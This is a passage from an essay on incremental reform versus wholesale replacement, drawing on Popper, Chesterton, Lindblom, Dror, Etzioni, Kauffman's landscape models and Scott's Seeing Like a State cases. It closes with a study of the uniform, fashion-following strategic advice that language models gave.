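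Popper starts from the premise that nobody can foresee all the effects of a reform, so reformers have to learn from their mistakes. That requires tracing a bad result to its cause, which Popper argues in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) becomes impossible when they change too much at once. If school attendance drops after a government changes one rule, that rule is the obvious suspect. If the government changed ten rules, any of them could be the cause, and so could any of the 45 pairs of rules that might do harm only in combination.

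Reformers also need to hear about their mistakes, but Popper thinks rebuilding a whole society takes strong central power over many years, and rulers with that much power tend to suppress complaints. By the time they finish, they or their successors may want a different society. He adds that people agree much more readily about what is wrong now than about what an ideal society would look like.

The argument about power fits the state schemes that the political scientist James C. Scott later studied, but it doesn't apply to every comprehensive plan. An elected government can redesign its whole pension system while newspapers are free to criticize the government and voters can remove it. The argument about learning applies more widely, but it depends on reforms having much the same effect alone as together. If two changes work only together, a reformer who tries them separately will wrongly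 conclude that neither works.

Popper's piecemeal engineering also permits larger reforms than its name suggests. He wrote that piecemeal and Utopian engineers differ less in the scale of what they attempt than in their caution and readiness for surprises. Health insurance for a whole country could count as piecemeal if the government expected to revise it.

### Chesterton's fence

In *The Thing* (1929), the English writer G. K. Chesterton imagined two reformers who find a fence across a road. One sees no use for it and wants to clear it away. The other tells him to go away and think, and says he may be allowed to remove it once he has found out what it was for.

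Chesterton argues that fences don't grow by themselves, so somebody put this one up for a reason, and a person who doesn't know the reason can't tell whether it still holds. Spolsky made nearly the same argument about odd-looking lines in old code, but he concluded that programmers should keep the program. Chesterton's conclusion is weaker, because reformers who know why the fence is there may still pull it down if they decide that its purpose was bad or that the fence no longer serves that purpose. His rule requires an explanation before demolition and is neutral between repair and replacement after that.

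Both premises have exceptions. Some customs and office routines grew up without anybody intending them. Others had a reason, but everyone who knew it is dead, and under a strict reading of the rule the fence would stay forever. The road also stays blocked while people investigate. A sensible version of the rule would require more investigation where a mistake would do more damage. If the worst likely outcome is a few escaped sheep, the reformers could open the fence for a week and watch.

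### Dror's three conditions

Yehezkel Dror, an Israeli political scientist, published the most direct reply to Lindblom in 1964. In *Muddling Through: "Science" or Inertia?*, Dror accepts that small steps are often sensible but argues that they suit only a society that is already fairly stable and content. He gives three conditions:

1. The results of present policy are tolerable, so that small improvements are enough.
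2. The problem stays much the same over time. Otherwise experience with the old problem is a poor guide to the new one.
3. The means of dealing with the problem also stay much the same. A new technology or discovery can offer options that nobody would find by adjusting the old policy.

Racial segregation in the United States was one of Dror's examples of the first condition failing. As people's values changed, results that officials had accepted became unacceptable, and slight improvements were not enough. Dror also worried that Lindblom's essay gave organizations, which already resist change, a scientific-sounding excuse for doing so.

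Dror's first condition is met when policymakers and the groups they depend on find the results tolerable, so a policy can meet it while being miserable for everybody else. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni similarly objected in 1967 that policy set by bargaining between interested parties will mostly reflect the interests of the strongest, and that people who are poor or unorganized will get little. Small steps make this worse, because each round of bargaining starts from the existing distribution of money and rights, and the groups that did well last time have more to bargain with.

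Lindblom came to share much of this worry. According to *Lindblom's lament*, by *Inquiry and Change* (1990) he was complaining that inequality, conformity and political docility narrow what people think to ask for, so society responds late to pressing problems. He thought the options under discussion were narrower than even incrementalism would allow, and he did not blame incrementalism.

Unequal power counts against Lindblom's claim that mutual adjustment protects almost everyone, but it is a weak argument for putting planners in charge, since the powerful may also write the comprehensive plan. Popper would say that a bad plan then does more damage than a bad compromise.

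Small steps can also have no effect. In *Some Normative Implications of a Systems View of Policymaking*, a paper for the research institute RAND, Dror argues that the rest of a system may neutralize an improvement that stays below a critical threshold. For example, an agency that must adopt a new planning method can fill in the forms and carry on as before. An official who tried the method on a small scale would conclude that it was useless, when in fact the trial was too small.

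### A better design that no single step reaches

Sweden switched all traffic from driving on the left to driving on the right early on the morning of September 3, 1967. Switching one group of vehicles first, such as trucks, would have put oncoming traffic on the same side of the road. The case shows that some systems work under the old rule or the new one but not under a mix of the two.

A hospital with two departments shows the same problem in numbers. The wards write prescriptions and the pharmacy fills them, either on paper or electronically. If only one department goes electronic, staff have to retype or print every prescription. Suppose the four combinations have these values to the hospital:

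| | Pharmacy on paper | Pharmacy electronic |
|---|---|---|
| Wards on paper | 5 | 3 |
| Wards electronic | 3 | 8 |

The manager changes one department at a time and keeps only the changes that help. Moving the wards to the electronic system lowers the value from 5 to 3, so the manager moves them back. The same happens with the pharmacy, so the hospital stays at 5, although a value of 8 is possible. Mathematicians call such a position a local optimum, meaning that no single change improves it but a better design exists.

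The trap depends entirely on how the parts interact. If each electronic department added 1.5 regardless of the other, the values would be 5, 6.5 and 8 for zero, one and two electronic departments, and a cautious manager would reach the best design without a plan.

The manager can escape the trap by changing both departments at once, or by accepting a temporary drop to 3 on the way to 8, at the risk that the money runs out halfway. Another option is to improve the mixture. If a program printed the wards' electronic prescriptions neatly for the pharmacy and raised that mixture to 6, the path would run 5, 6, 8. Like the façade in a gradual software replacement, the program costs money and is later discarded. Finally, a hospital with several buildings could change both departments in just one of them, a small-scale complete replacement that Popper would have little reason to object to.

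The table also assumes that the manager knows all four numbers. In practice, the 5 comes from experience and the 8 from a forecast, possibly the vendor's. Suppose the full change works with probability p, and a failure leaves the hospital with a value of 1. The change is worth trying, on average, if:

8p + 1(1 − p) > 5

That requires p to be above 4/7, about 57 percent. If staff can return to paper after a failure, leaving the hospital at 4 instead of 1, the condition becomes 8p + 4(1 − p) > 5, and p only has to exceed 25 percent. So the local-optimum argument proves that an organization taking small steps can get stuck, but deciding whether to jump still requires the knowledge that Lindblom thought officials lacked.

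### Search on rugged landscapes

Real systems have far more than two parts. The biologist Stuart Kauffman used a model to study how such systems improve, and researchers later applied it to firms. Each possible design is a point on a landscape, its height is its value, and its neighbors are the designs that differ from it in one part. The model's two settings are N, the number of parts, and K, the number of other parts that affect how much each part contributes.

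When K is 0, every part contributes independently. The landscape has a single peak, and anyone who keeps making improvements one part at a time will reach it. As K rises, the landscape becomes rugged, with many peaks of different heights. When every part affects every other and each part has two versions, the average number of local peaks is:

peaks = 2^N / (N + 1)

With 10 parts, that gives about 93 peaks among 1,024 designs. Someone who takes only improving steps will stop at one of these peaks, probably not the highest.

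This seems to favor large jumps, which change many parts at once, but Kauffman found that jumps succeed less often as a system improves. If a jump amounts to picking a new design at random, its chance of success is the share of designs that are better than the present one. That chance is one in two for a system that beats half of all designs, and one in a hundred for a system that beats 99 percent of them. On average, each success leaves about half as many better designs to find, so the expected wait for the next success roughly doubles. Once a system is already good, a small step does better unless the landscape is extremely rugged, because it keeps most of what works and the result is likely to be about as good as the present system.

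In this model, large jumps help early, when the system performs poorly, and small steps help later. This agrees with Dror's first condition. Daniel Levinthal, who studies organizations, used the model in 1997 to simulate firms whose environment changes. Firms with tightly connected parts had trouble adapting by small steps, and their survival depended more on a successful jump to a different form.

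The model leaves out foresight, which is central to the case for planning. Engineers who design a new bridge don't pick its parts at random, and a government can copy a pension system that already works next door. A jump guided by good theory or another country's experience should succeed much more often than a random one. The model also assumes that each design has a single height that everybody can see immediately. In practice, people disagree about how good many policies are, and they may wait years to find out. Kauffman's result is therefore a stronger argument against blind jumps from a good position than against jumps that somebody has reason to expect will succeed.

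### Etzioni's mixed scanning

In the 1967 article, Etzioni proposed combining the two methods in an approach he called mixed scanning, which he explained with weather satellites. A planner following the root method would photograph the entire sky in full detail and have more pictures than they could handle. An incrementalist would look closely at the places where storms had formed recently and miss a storm somewhere new. Etzioni would use two cameras, one to cover the whole sky roughly and another to examine whatever looked suspicious in the first camera's pictures.

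Etzioni separated fundamental policy decisions, which set a direction, from the incremental ones that follow. He pointed to US defense spending, which rose from about 5 percent of national output to about 10 percent when the Korean War began and stayed near that level for the rest of the decade. The later budgets look incremental only because the large decision in 1950 had already set the level of spending.

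In *The Active Society* (1968), Etzioni turned the idea into a procedure:

1. List the main options, including ones that seem unrealistic.
2. Look at each briefly and drop any with a crippling objection, such as a lack of means, a conflict with basic values or certain political defeat.
3. Examine the remaining options in more detail, and repeat until one is left.
4. Carry it out in stages, with the cheap and reversible steps first and the expensive, irreversible ones last.
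5. Review the details often and the overall direction from time to time, and keep some money in reserve.

A hospital manager who followed this procedure would notice in the second or third step that the wards and the pharmacy depend on each other, and would plan for them together. Rejecting options for one fatal flaw also takes much less knowledge than ranking all of them, which partly answers Lindblom's objection. But Etzioni leaves officials to decide how wide the first look should be and how often to repeat it, and those decisions determine whether they notice a major problem.

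### Lindblom's reply

Lindblom answered his critics in *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through* (1979), twenty years after his first essay. He separated three ideas that his readers, and sometimes he himself, had confused: taking small political steps, analyzing only options close to present policy, and mutual adjustment between interested parties. A government could do either of the first two without the other, and mutual adjustment can produce large changes as well as small ones.

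Lindblom argued that a fast series of small changes can alter a society more than a rare large one, partly because small changes provoke less opposition. For example, a benefit that rises by 5 percent every year doubles in about 15 years, while a legislature that raises it only once in that time, by 50 percent, leaves it well short of double. A series of small steps can also add up to a full replacement, as with Fowler's strangler fig.

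But making small changes faster doesn't help with a local optimum. The hospital manager can try a single change every week and still end up back at 5. Lindblom partly conceded this by recommending that analysts also think broadly and speculatively about distant possibilities, which brings him close to Etzioni. *Assessing incrementalism* concludes that if incrementalism always combines small steps with this kind of thinking, it differs little from its rival.

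An older definition would have prevented some of the quarrel. *Assessing incrementalism* reports that in 1953 Robert Dahl and Lindblom counted a larger change as incremental if people knew about as much about its consequences as about those of existing policy. On that definition, the size of a change matters only as a sign of how much people know about its consequences. A country that adopts its neighbor's well-studied pension system makes a big change with fairly well-known consequences.

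### Long calm and sudden change

Lindblom also claimed to describe how democracies actually make policy. "Policy does not move in leaps and bounds," he wrote in 1959. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), however, the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones followed US policy on subjects such as nuclear power, pesticides and smoking over decades and found long stretches of small change broken by short bursts of large change. They called this pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term borrowed from biology.

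Their explanation starts from the same limits on attention that Lindblom had used to explain small steps. According to the textbook chapter *Punctuated Equilibrium*, decision-makers can't consider every issue at once, so they ignore most of them. A few specialists handle each neglected policy and adjust it slightly each year. When a policy draws wider attention, new people arrive with new views of the problem and may overturn it quickly. American nuclear power followed this pattern. Its supporters controlled the issue in the 1950s, but by the 1970s opponents had got courts, state governments and other committees of Congress to consider their objections.

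*A general empirical law of public budgets* reports that yearly budget changes in many Western democracies follow a power law, as the worst cost overruns did in Flyvbjerg and colleagues' data. Most changes are tiny, but a few are huge. The pattern appears in presidential and parliamentary systems and at different levels of government. Jones has since helped to qualify the result. In *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods*, Fatke, Breunig and Jones (2020) warn that the usual plots can mislead researchers into seeing a power law, so the exact formula is uncertain. Budgets for whole departments also change more smoothly than those for individual programs, some of which start or end in a single year.

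Institutions also contribute to the bursts. Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, studied the United States, Belgium and Denmark and found that friction, the resistance a proposal meets from rules and procedures, increases as the proposal nears a final decision. Friction blocks small corrections, so problems build up until the pressure for change overcomes it, and the correction is then large.

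These findings describe what governments do, but they don't show that the large changes were wise. They do undermine a reassuring reading of Lindblom, in which a democracy that avoids grand plans will correct itself gradually. Officials who put off small repairs may end up having to replace a system suddenly, under pressure and with little time to compare designs.

### When each method is the better choice

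Few of the writers in this dispute would use one method for everything. Their arguments support different choices in different conditions:

| | Small steps | An overall plan |
|---|---|---|
| Present results | Tolerable | So bad that a failed attempt would lose little |
| Links between parts | Each part can improve alone | The parts work only if they change together |
| Knowledge | Reliable only close to present policy | Good theory, a full trial or another country's experience |
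| Effects of a small change | Quick to appear and easy to trace | Invisible below a threshold |
| Goals | People disagree, but can accept the same next step | People broadly agree |
| Affected groups | Able to object and get a correction | Shut out of the bargaining, but able to influence the plan |

Knowledge of an issue and agreement on goals often develop together. *Incrementalism and Public Policy-Making* argues that large departures from existing policy are more likely to work and to last after long experience with an issue has produced both. In that case, small steps help a later, larger one succeed.

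The conditions can also conflict, and the hardest case is a system with terrible results that nobody knows how to replace. If the hospital's paper system is worth 2 instead of 5, and a failed change is still worth 1, the full change is worth trying when 1 + 7p > 2. The probability of success, p, then only has to exceed 1/7, or about 14 percent, compared with 57 percent before. Dror is right that a bad starting point can justify a gamble. But if p is 20 percent, the gamble is still likely to fail, and it looks attractive only because the manager rated the old system at 2. If the manager underrated it because nobody wrote down what the paper forms prevented, the calculation is wrong, and the manager should have asked Chesterton's question about the fence first.

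## What happened to large schemes for remaking societies and organizations

Nobody has a complete list of past attempts to replace whole systems, and the best-known study, James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998), is about failures. Scott asked why well-meant government plans led to some of the worst disasters of the twentieth century, including collective farming in the Soviet Union and forced resettlement in Africa. His explanation involves much more than the size of the plans.

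### Four conditions for a disaster

Scott argues that the worst cases need four things at once:

1. The state simplifies what it governs. Officials replace complicated local arrangements, such as shared rights to a pasture, with standard ones that they can record and tax. Scott calls this making a society "legible".
2. Officials and experts believe in high modernism, Scott's name for the confidence that they can redesign society from above on scientific lines.
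3. An authoritarian government is willing to force the design on people.
4. Society is too weak to resist, often because of war, revolution or colonial rule.

Scott doesn't consider simplification or high modernism dangerous on its own. Simplification is an ordinary tool of government, and he thinks public health and relief for the poor depend on it. High-modernist planners in a parliamentary country have to negotiate with organized citizens, and the result may be a useful reform.

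These conditions allow a government to carry out a bad plan. Scott argues that such plans are bad because they leave out practical knowledge, which he calls by the Greek word mētis. People get it only from experience, and no plan contains all of it. When employees hold a work-to-rule strike, they follow the official rules exactly, and production almost stops. Scott also cites a study of two East German factories that relied on employees in modest jobs, some of whom improvised repairs to old machines while others drove around the country trading soap powder and wine for spare parts. Planners who ignore such work, or move people to places where their experience is useless, lose knowledge that their plans need.

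This resembles Spolsky's argument that old code contains knowledge recorded nowhere else. It also has an older source in the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued against socialist economists before the Second World War that central planners could never gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people. DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, complains that Scott barely acknowledges Hayek.

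### Spruce forests in Germany

Scott's opening case begins with a shortage of wood. Between about 1765 and 1800, officials in Prussia and Saxony worked out how to measure a forest. In one method, assistants walked side by side through a sample plot with boxes of nails in five colors, one for each size of tree. They put a nail of the matching color in every tree, and the nails left over showed how many trees of each size the plot contained. Mathematicians calculated the usable wood in a standard tree, and foresters used the figures to make tables predicting a forest's yield.

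The foresters then remade the forests to fit the tables. They cleared the underbrush and planted straight rows of same-age trees, often all Norway spruce. The first crop, which took up to 80 years to mature, reversed the decline in the wood supply and made forest land more profitable, but peasants lost the grazing, food and medicines that the mixed forests had provided.

The damage took about a century to show clearly. Over two or three generations of pure spruce, production fell by 20 to 30 percent. The first crop had apparently been living off soil that the old forest had built up. The foresters had cleared away dead wood and underbrush, which replenished the soil and provided habitats for insects, birds and mammals that also helped replenish it. Rows of identical trees were also more vulnerable to storms and pests. Foresters later put up nesting boxes for birds and had schoolchildren look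 after ant colonies, with mixed results.

The foresters' main problem was missing information. Nobody at the time understood how the soil stayed fertile, and the early harvests showed no sign of trouble. Lindblom's method of taking a small step and watching the result would have helped little, because the damage took a century to appear. Keeping some of the mixed forest would have helped more, by limiting the loss and giving foresters something to compare with the spruce.

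The case is weaker evidence against replacement than it first seems. The drop of 20 to 30 percent compares later spruce crops with earlier ones, not with the forests that spruce replaced, many of which had been badly damaged by overcutting. If, for example, a damaged forest yielded 60 units of wood, the first spruce crop 100 and later crops 75, the replacement would still have produced more wood in every generation. In his review of the book for the London Review of Books, the economist Paul Seabright objects that Scott never makes clear whether Germany would have been better off without scientific forestry.

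### Forced villages in Tanzania

When Tanzania became independent, about 11 million of its 12 million rural people lived scattered across the countryside. Julius Nyerere, its first leader, wanted them to live in villages, where the government could provide schools, clinics, clean water and tractors. In 1967 he proposed cooperative villages under the name ujamaa, roughly "familyhood", and insisted that joining be voluntary.

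Few people moved to the new villages voluntarily, and officials began to apply pressure. In 1970 Nyerere decided that everyone in Dodoma, a region prone to drought, should move within 14 months. Officials announced that only people in the new villages would receive famine relief, and planning teams had one day to design each village. In December 1973 Nyerere made village living compulsory across the country. By 1976 the campaign had moved at least 5 million people. Police and officials pulled down or burned the houses of families who refused to leave, and burned other houses to stop people from going back to them.

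According to Nyerere, the number of people living in villages rose from about 2 million in 1973 to 9.1 million in June 1975, and later to 13 million. The increase of 11 million is more than twice Scott's minimum for the number of people moved. Part of the gap is probably due to officials in some regions who simply declared existing settlements to be planned villages. Regions also competed to report large numbers. One official said his district dropped its plan to proceed selectively after hearing that another region had almost finished.

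The new villages failed as places to farm. About 60 percent were on semiarid land unsuitable for permanent cultivation, and officials often chose sites near main roads instead of near water or good soil. Many farmers lived too far from their fields to protect their crops from pests, and crowding spread disease among people and livestock. Agricultural officers wanted one crop per field in straight rows, although many farmers grew several crops together and research was beginning to support that practice. From 1973 to 1975 the government spent 1.2 billion shillings on imported food, enough, Nyerere said, to buy a cow for every family. Scott blames the campaign for the fall in production, but the imports began in 1973 and the national order came only that December, so the campaign can't explain the whole shortage.

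Force, haste and ignorance all contributed. Scott thinks ignorance would have been enough, because even with more time and skill the government could never have learned what each group of farmers knew about its land. Three comparisons help to separate these causes:

- **The Ruvuma villages.** From 1960, young local members of Nyerere's party founded villages that practiced communal farming without orders from above. There were eventually 15, and neighboring villages envied their school and milling cooperative. After they refused to grow tobacco for the government, it banned their association in 1968. People could evidently live this way by choice, though the villages received so much outside money that nobody can tell whether they would have supported themselves.
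- **The groundnut scheme.** After the Second World War, Britain's colonial government and a subsidiary of Unilever planned to clear 3 million acres of the same country to grow peanuts. They surveyed the land in nine weeks, much of it from the air, and did no trials. By 1950 they had cleared less than a tenth of it and harvested fewer peanuts than they had sown. The managers bypassed local farmers instead of forcing them to take part, so haste and ignorance were enough to ruin this plan.
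- **Soviet collective farms.** These managed fairly well with wheat, which needs little attention between sowing and harvest. They did badly with fruit, vegetables and eggs, which came mostly from the tiny private plots of the farms' members. The same government ran all the collective farms, so force alone can't explain the difference. Local skill can, although people also worked harder on plots whose produce they could keep.

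The Tanzanian scheme did achieve one of its aims, which was to strengthen national identity. Carlitz, Morjaria and colleagues (2022), in *State-Building in a Diverse Society*, compared people who were of primary school age during the campaign with people slightly older or younger, in districts where the government had moved many people into villages and districts where it had moved few. About two decades after the policy ended, people who had been at school in heavily resettled districts identified more with Tanzania and less with their ethnic group. The men were also more likely to marry outside their ethnic group. People schooled in these districts were also more willing to accept one-party rule, which the researchers count as a drawback.

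Resettlement by itself seems to have had little effect on national identity. Carlitz and colleagues attribute the change mainly to a new school curriculum, which worked better where resettlement had broken up the old village hierarchy. Whether the scheme "failed" therefore depends partly on which goal one examines, though their result doesn't bear on harvests or make up for burned houses.

### What critics say Scott left out

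Scott's cases, like the famous failed rewrites, don't give a failure rate. Seabright argues that people are drawn to stories in which textbook knowledge fails. He describes a couple in southern France who had never made wine, followed two professors' advice on where and how to grow the grapes, and soon produced one of the region's most admired wines, an outcome few people would expect. He also notes that infant mortality fell enormously when modern hygiene replaced folk practices such as cutting umbilical cords with dirty sickles.

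DeLong asks why Scott chose German forestry instead of England's agricultural revolution, in which farmers experimented systematically to find sustainable ways to rotate crops and feed the soil. The English example is a better defense of scientific knowledge than of comprehensive plans, because farmers who experiment can reject what doesn't work.

Seabright objects mainly to the word "failure". If Scott means that ambitious plans achieve less than their supporters hoped, he is obviously right, but the point is minor. If he means that the world would have been better off without them, that is true of Soviet collectivization but not of scientific agriculture, and Scott discusses both in the same terms. Scott does say that he is not making a blanket case against planning, and that many of the societies planners wanted to replace were so unjust that almost anything seemed better. Such societies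 don't meet Dror's first condition for small steps, which is that present results are tolerable.

Other critics think Scott blames the wrong condition. *A review of Seeing Like a State in six tweets* compares his list of conditions to blaming a wildfire on dry brush, a long drought, strong winds and an arsonist. The reviewer sees the authoritarian state as the arsonist and thinks the book should have been mainly a critique of authoritarianism. Lal (2014), in *Self reliance and the state*, questions accounts that trace Tanzania's problems to something common to all states that pursue development, and connects the popularity of those accounts to a growing distrust of the state.

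The arsonist comparison fits the human suffering better than the economic failures. The spruce and the peanuts failed without anyone burning houses. Missing knowledge can ruin a plan without any force, but force lets a government apply the plan to millions of people and continue after they object. Scott largely accepts this when he says that high modernism can lead to useful reform where citizens can resist, so his argument gives little reason to oppose a large replacement in a country where people can refuse it.

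### The metric system

Scott's book uses France's reform of its weights and measures, a sweeping change that worked, as an example of simplification. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2017) quotes his description of the old units. A pint was 0.93 liters in Paris and 3.33 liters in Précy-sous-Thil. Lords exploited the confusion by lending grain in small baskets and demanding repayment in large ones. By one estimate, the bushel used to collect the main feudal rent grew by a third between 1674 and 1716. People complained about such practices in their lists of grievances before the Revolution, and the revolutionary government replaced the old units with a single system based on the meter.

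The metric system was a very comprehensive plan, designed by the kind of rational reformers Scott distrusts, but it needed very little local knowledge. A meter is equally useful on clay and on sand, whereas a farming method may not be. Many people also wanted uniform measures, while not many wanted the Tanzanian villages.

Even so, shopkeepers and customers took decades to adopt the metric system, which legislators could design all at once. In 1812 France allowed units that resembled the traditional ones, and it made the metric system compulsory again only in 1840.

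### Fast and slow reform after communism

When communist governments collapsed in Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union, their successors had to replace central planning with markets. Some economists recommended doing this as fast as possible, partly because a half-reformed economy might work worse than either a planned or a market economy. Others wanted to build laws, courts and banks before freeing prices and selling state companies. Over two dozen countries made this choice at about the same time, so their experience seems to offer a better test than a handful of famous disasters.

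Some economists who compared these countries found that those that freed prices and trade sooner also recovered sooner, while others found that most of the difference came from the countries' starting points. Poland freed most prices at the beginning of 1990, and Russia did the same two years later. By 1996 Poland produced more than it had in 1989, while Russia's output fell for most of the decade. Both countries freed prices quickly, so the speed of price reform can't explain the contrast. But their starting points differed, as communists had ruled Russia for over 70 years and Poland for about 45, and most Polish farmland had stayed in private hands.

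A simple example shows how starting points can mislead. Suppose that speed has no effect at all. After ten years, every country with a good start produces 110 percent of its old output and every country with a poor start produces 70 percent. Governments with a good start are also more likely to choose fast reform:

| | Fast reform | Slow reform |
|---|---|---|
| Countries with a good start (110) | 3 | 1 |
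| Countries with a poor start (70) | 1 | 3 |
| Average output | 100 | 80 |

Fast reform appears to add 20 points, although it had no effect. Economists can adjust for starting points, but they have few countries to compare and many other differences to adjust for, including distance from Western Europe, wars and dependence on Soviet trade. Supporters of gradual reform often cite China, which let markets grow beside its plan from the late 1970s. But China also had a different starting point, since most of its workers were farmers, not employees of state factories.

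"Fast" reform also covers changes that can't happen at the same speed. A government can free prices in a day, but it needs years to train judges and bank supervisors. Rapid reformers could tear down the old system long before they could finish the new one, and some of the harm blamed on speed may come from that gap.

In 1999, Seabright thought the "dash to the market" had gone wrong in many ways but had not failed in the way totalitarian communism had. His stricter test was whether people would have been better off without it, and a badly executed replacement of a very bad system may still pass that test.

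### Reorganizing British government departments

British governments often replace organizations, without violence and with scrutiny from Parliament and the press. The prime minister can create, merge or abolish departments. The National Audit Office (2010), which examines public spending, counted 25 departments created since 1980, 13 of which no longer existed. The United States created two in the same period and kept both. This may be partly because an American president needs an act of Congress to create a department.

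A department that lasts only a few years has little time to repay the cost of setting it up, though its closure doesn't prove that creating it was a mistake. Gordon Brown created the Department for Innovation, Universities and Skills in 2007, and within two years the government had merged it into another department. According to Civil Service World's *What does a century of MoG changes tell us about Burnham’s approach*, Brown created it to solve a problem in managing the cabinet. If so, the reorganization wasn't a response to a fault in the old departments.

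*Making and breaking Whitehall departments*, a May 2010 report by White and Dunleavy, draws on interviews with senior civil servants who had been through mergers and splits over the previous 30 years. In a summary for the London School of Economics, they describe the changes as "usually poorly managed and always costly", often announced at short notice and planned in secret. According to the summary's title, hasty changes can disrupt departments for up to two years.

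The cost estimates are rough. The Institute for Government's *Creating and dismantling government departments* (2019) puts the direct cost of a new department at £15 million or more. Johnstone (2019), in *IfG reveals £15m cost of setting up new departments*, reports that the total can reach £34 million including work lost while staff adjust, and that creating the Department for Work and Pensions in 2001 cost over £170 million. The TaxPayers' Alliance's *What does civil service reorganisation mean for taxpayers?* traces the £15 million figure to a cost model in the 2010 report, so it was not a new estimate in 2019.

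Civil Service World gives the institute's assumption about lost work as roughly 20 percent of the productivity of a fifth of the staff for at least ten months. That comes to:

0.20 × 0.20 × 10/12 = 0.033

So a department loses about 3.3 percent of a year's work. A reorganization that made the whole department 1 percent more productive would take a little over three years to make up that loss, and some departments don't last that long.

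It is unclear whether reorganizations produce such gains. The TaxPayers' Alliance's *Changing the machinery of Government* reports the audit office's finding that 90 reorganizations between 2005 and 2009 cost £780 million, or almost £9 million each. The auditors didn't subtract any benefits from this figure because they found little evidence of measurable ones. They also judged that public bodies were very poor at identifying what reorganizations cost. If nobody measures the results, a lack of evidence for benefits is only weak evidence that there were none. Cost is also a poor guide to whether a reorganization worked, since the Department for Work and Pensions was far more expensive than most and still exists.

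Hallsworth, White and Halpern say that Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, believed the "frictional cost" of changing departments very often exceeds the benefit. The interviews and cost figures support this view but don't prove it. They are better evidence against reorganizing in a hurry, because White and Dunleavy mostly complain about short notice and poor preparation, and a government could fix both and still replace a department.

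### "Don't automate, obliterate"

Companies have their own version of the comprehensive plan. In a 2010 essay for Cato Unbound, Scott warned that large businesses often end up seeing like a state. Hammer (1990), in *Reengineering Work: Don't Automate, Obliterate*, argued that companies had streamlined and automated their existing procedures without getting the dramatic results they needed. He urged managers to discard those procedures and design new ones around what computers made possible, an approach that became known as business process reengineering.

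Suppose a warehouse clerk writes down each delivery, a purchasing clerk enters it again, and an accounts clerk compares the two records before paying the supplier. Automation would make each of the three jobs faster. *Business Process Reengineering*, a summary of Hammer's principles, instead recommends recording information once, where it arises, and letting the people who do the work make the decisions. The warehouse clerk would record the delivery on a computer and approve it on the spot, which would trigger the payment automatically and make the other two steps unnecessary.

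Scott and Hayek might have welcomed the authority that the clerk gains in this example, but they would have liked the method less. According to the summary, reengineering needs leaders with vision who can "outlast the cynics", and some of those cynics may be the employees who know why the accounts clerk was comparing records. Chesterton's question about the fence applies to that work too. If suppliers sometimes send damaged goods that only the purchasing department can recognize, the company will pay for them under the new process.

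The common claim that up to 70 percent of reengineering projects fail comes from a 1993 book by Hammer and James Champy. They estimated that 50 to 70 percent of companies didn't get the dramatic results they intended, but called the estimate unscientific and didn't describe a sample or a way of measuring success. Even if they were right, a company that hoped to halve its costs but cut them by only 20 percent would count as a failure. Hallsworth and colleagues quote a similar figure from the consultancy McKinsey, that almost 70 percent of private mergers don't achieve the expected savings and other gains. Both figures compare results with managers' hopes, not with what would have happened without the reengineering or merger.

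The founders' public apologies are better evidence that something went wrong. Hammer, Champy and Thomas Davenport all issued them from 1995 onward, according to strategy+business' *Revisiting Reengineering*. Critics had come to see reengineering as heartless, and the article suggests that its advocates perhaps should have gone further. The apologies show that people with good reason to defend the method saw serious faults in it, but they don't establish how often it failed.

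### Replacement without force, haste or ignorance

The best-documented cases differ in how much force the planners used, how long they took and what they didn't know:

| Scheme | Force | Preparation | What planners lacked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spruce forests | Villagers lost uses of the forest | Decades | Knowledge of how soil stays fertile | High yields, then a drop of 20 to 30 percent |
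| Groundnut scheme | Little against farmers | A nine-week survey | Knowledge of soil, rain and crop disease | Abandoned |
| Tanzanian villages | Widespread | About a day per village in the 1970 trial | Knowledge of land, water and pests | Farming suffered, national identity grew |
| Metric system | Legal compulsion | Decades to take hold | Little that mattered | Lasting success |
| British departments | None | Often very short | Measures of cost and benefit | Clear costs, few measured gains |

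In every clear failure, planners lacked at least one of three things: good information, enough time, or the consent of the people affected. The failures therefore don't show that replacement itself is a mistake. The cases also can't establish that it is safe, because writers picked most of them for having gone wrong, and replacements that meet all three conditions may be rare.

Missing knowledge is the most consistent problem, and it is harder to separate from replacement than force or haste is. A government can decide to ask permission or wait a year, but it can't get the knowledge it lacks just by deciding to. The more of a system it replaces, the more it needs to know. Someone who repairs one part can rely on the rest to keep working without having to understand why it works.

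Scott ends with four rules for planners: take small steps, prefer changes that are easy to undo, expect surprises, and assume that the people involved will later improve the design. Only the first limits the size of a change. A government could follow the other three while replacing a whole system, as long as it kept the old one available until the new one was shown to work. Tanzanian officials did the opposite when they burned houses to prevent families from returning. If they had left the houses standing for a few harvests, people could have gone back when a new village turned out to have no water.

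## What language models advise on business strategy and public policy

If language models prefer replacement in general, and not only in code, their advice to companies and governments should show it. Published tests give little sign of this preference. In most of them, models recommended moderate or fashionable options. The clearest exception is a Chinese model that proposed more sweeping welfare reforms than human researchers had. The evidence is thin, because many of the models are two or three years old and none of the studies made a model choose between repairing and replacing the same organization.

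### Seven choices for managers

Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, put seven common business dilemmas to seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Each time, the model had to choose between two strategies. "Trendslop" is the researchers' word for advice that follows management fashion instead of the company's situation. University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting*, a summary of the study, gives the models' usual answers to four of the dilemmas:

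| Choice | Usual advice |
|---|---|
| Offer something distinctive, or compete on low costs | Offer something distinctive |
| Use AI to help employees, or to automate their work | Help employees |
| Put the long term first, or the short term | The long term |
| Explore new businesses, or exploit existing strengths | ChatGPT tended to favor exploring, and other models leaned more toward exploiting |

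The other three choices were between central and local control, competition and collaboration, and radical and incremental innovation.

Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, reports that the study included 15,000 simulations. The researchers reworded the questions, asked for pros and cons, and changed the company from a start-up to a conglomerate, but the models mostly gave the same answers. Detailed descriptions of the company shifted the advice only modestly. The large number of runs gives a precise picture of how models answer the study's seven questions, but these are a small sample of what managers ask.

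Uniform advice is better evidence of a fault in a model than any single preference. Nobody knows how often companies should put the long term first, so a model that nearly always recommends it could in principle be right. But the same advice can't suit both a firm with ten years of cash in the bank and one that will miss its payroll next month, and a model that gives it to both is making poor use of the information it has about them.

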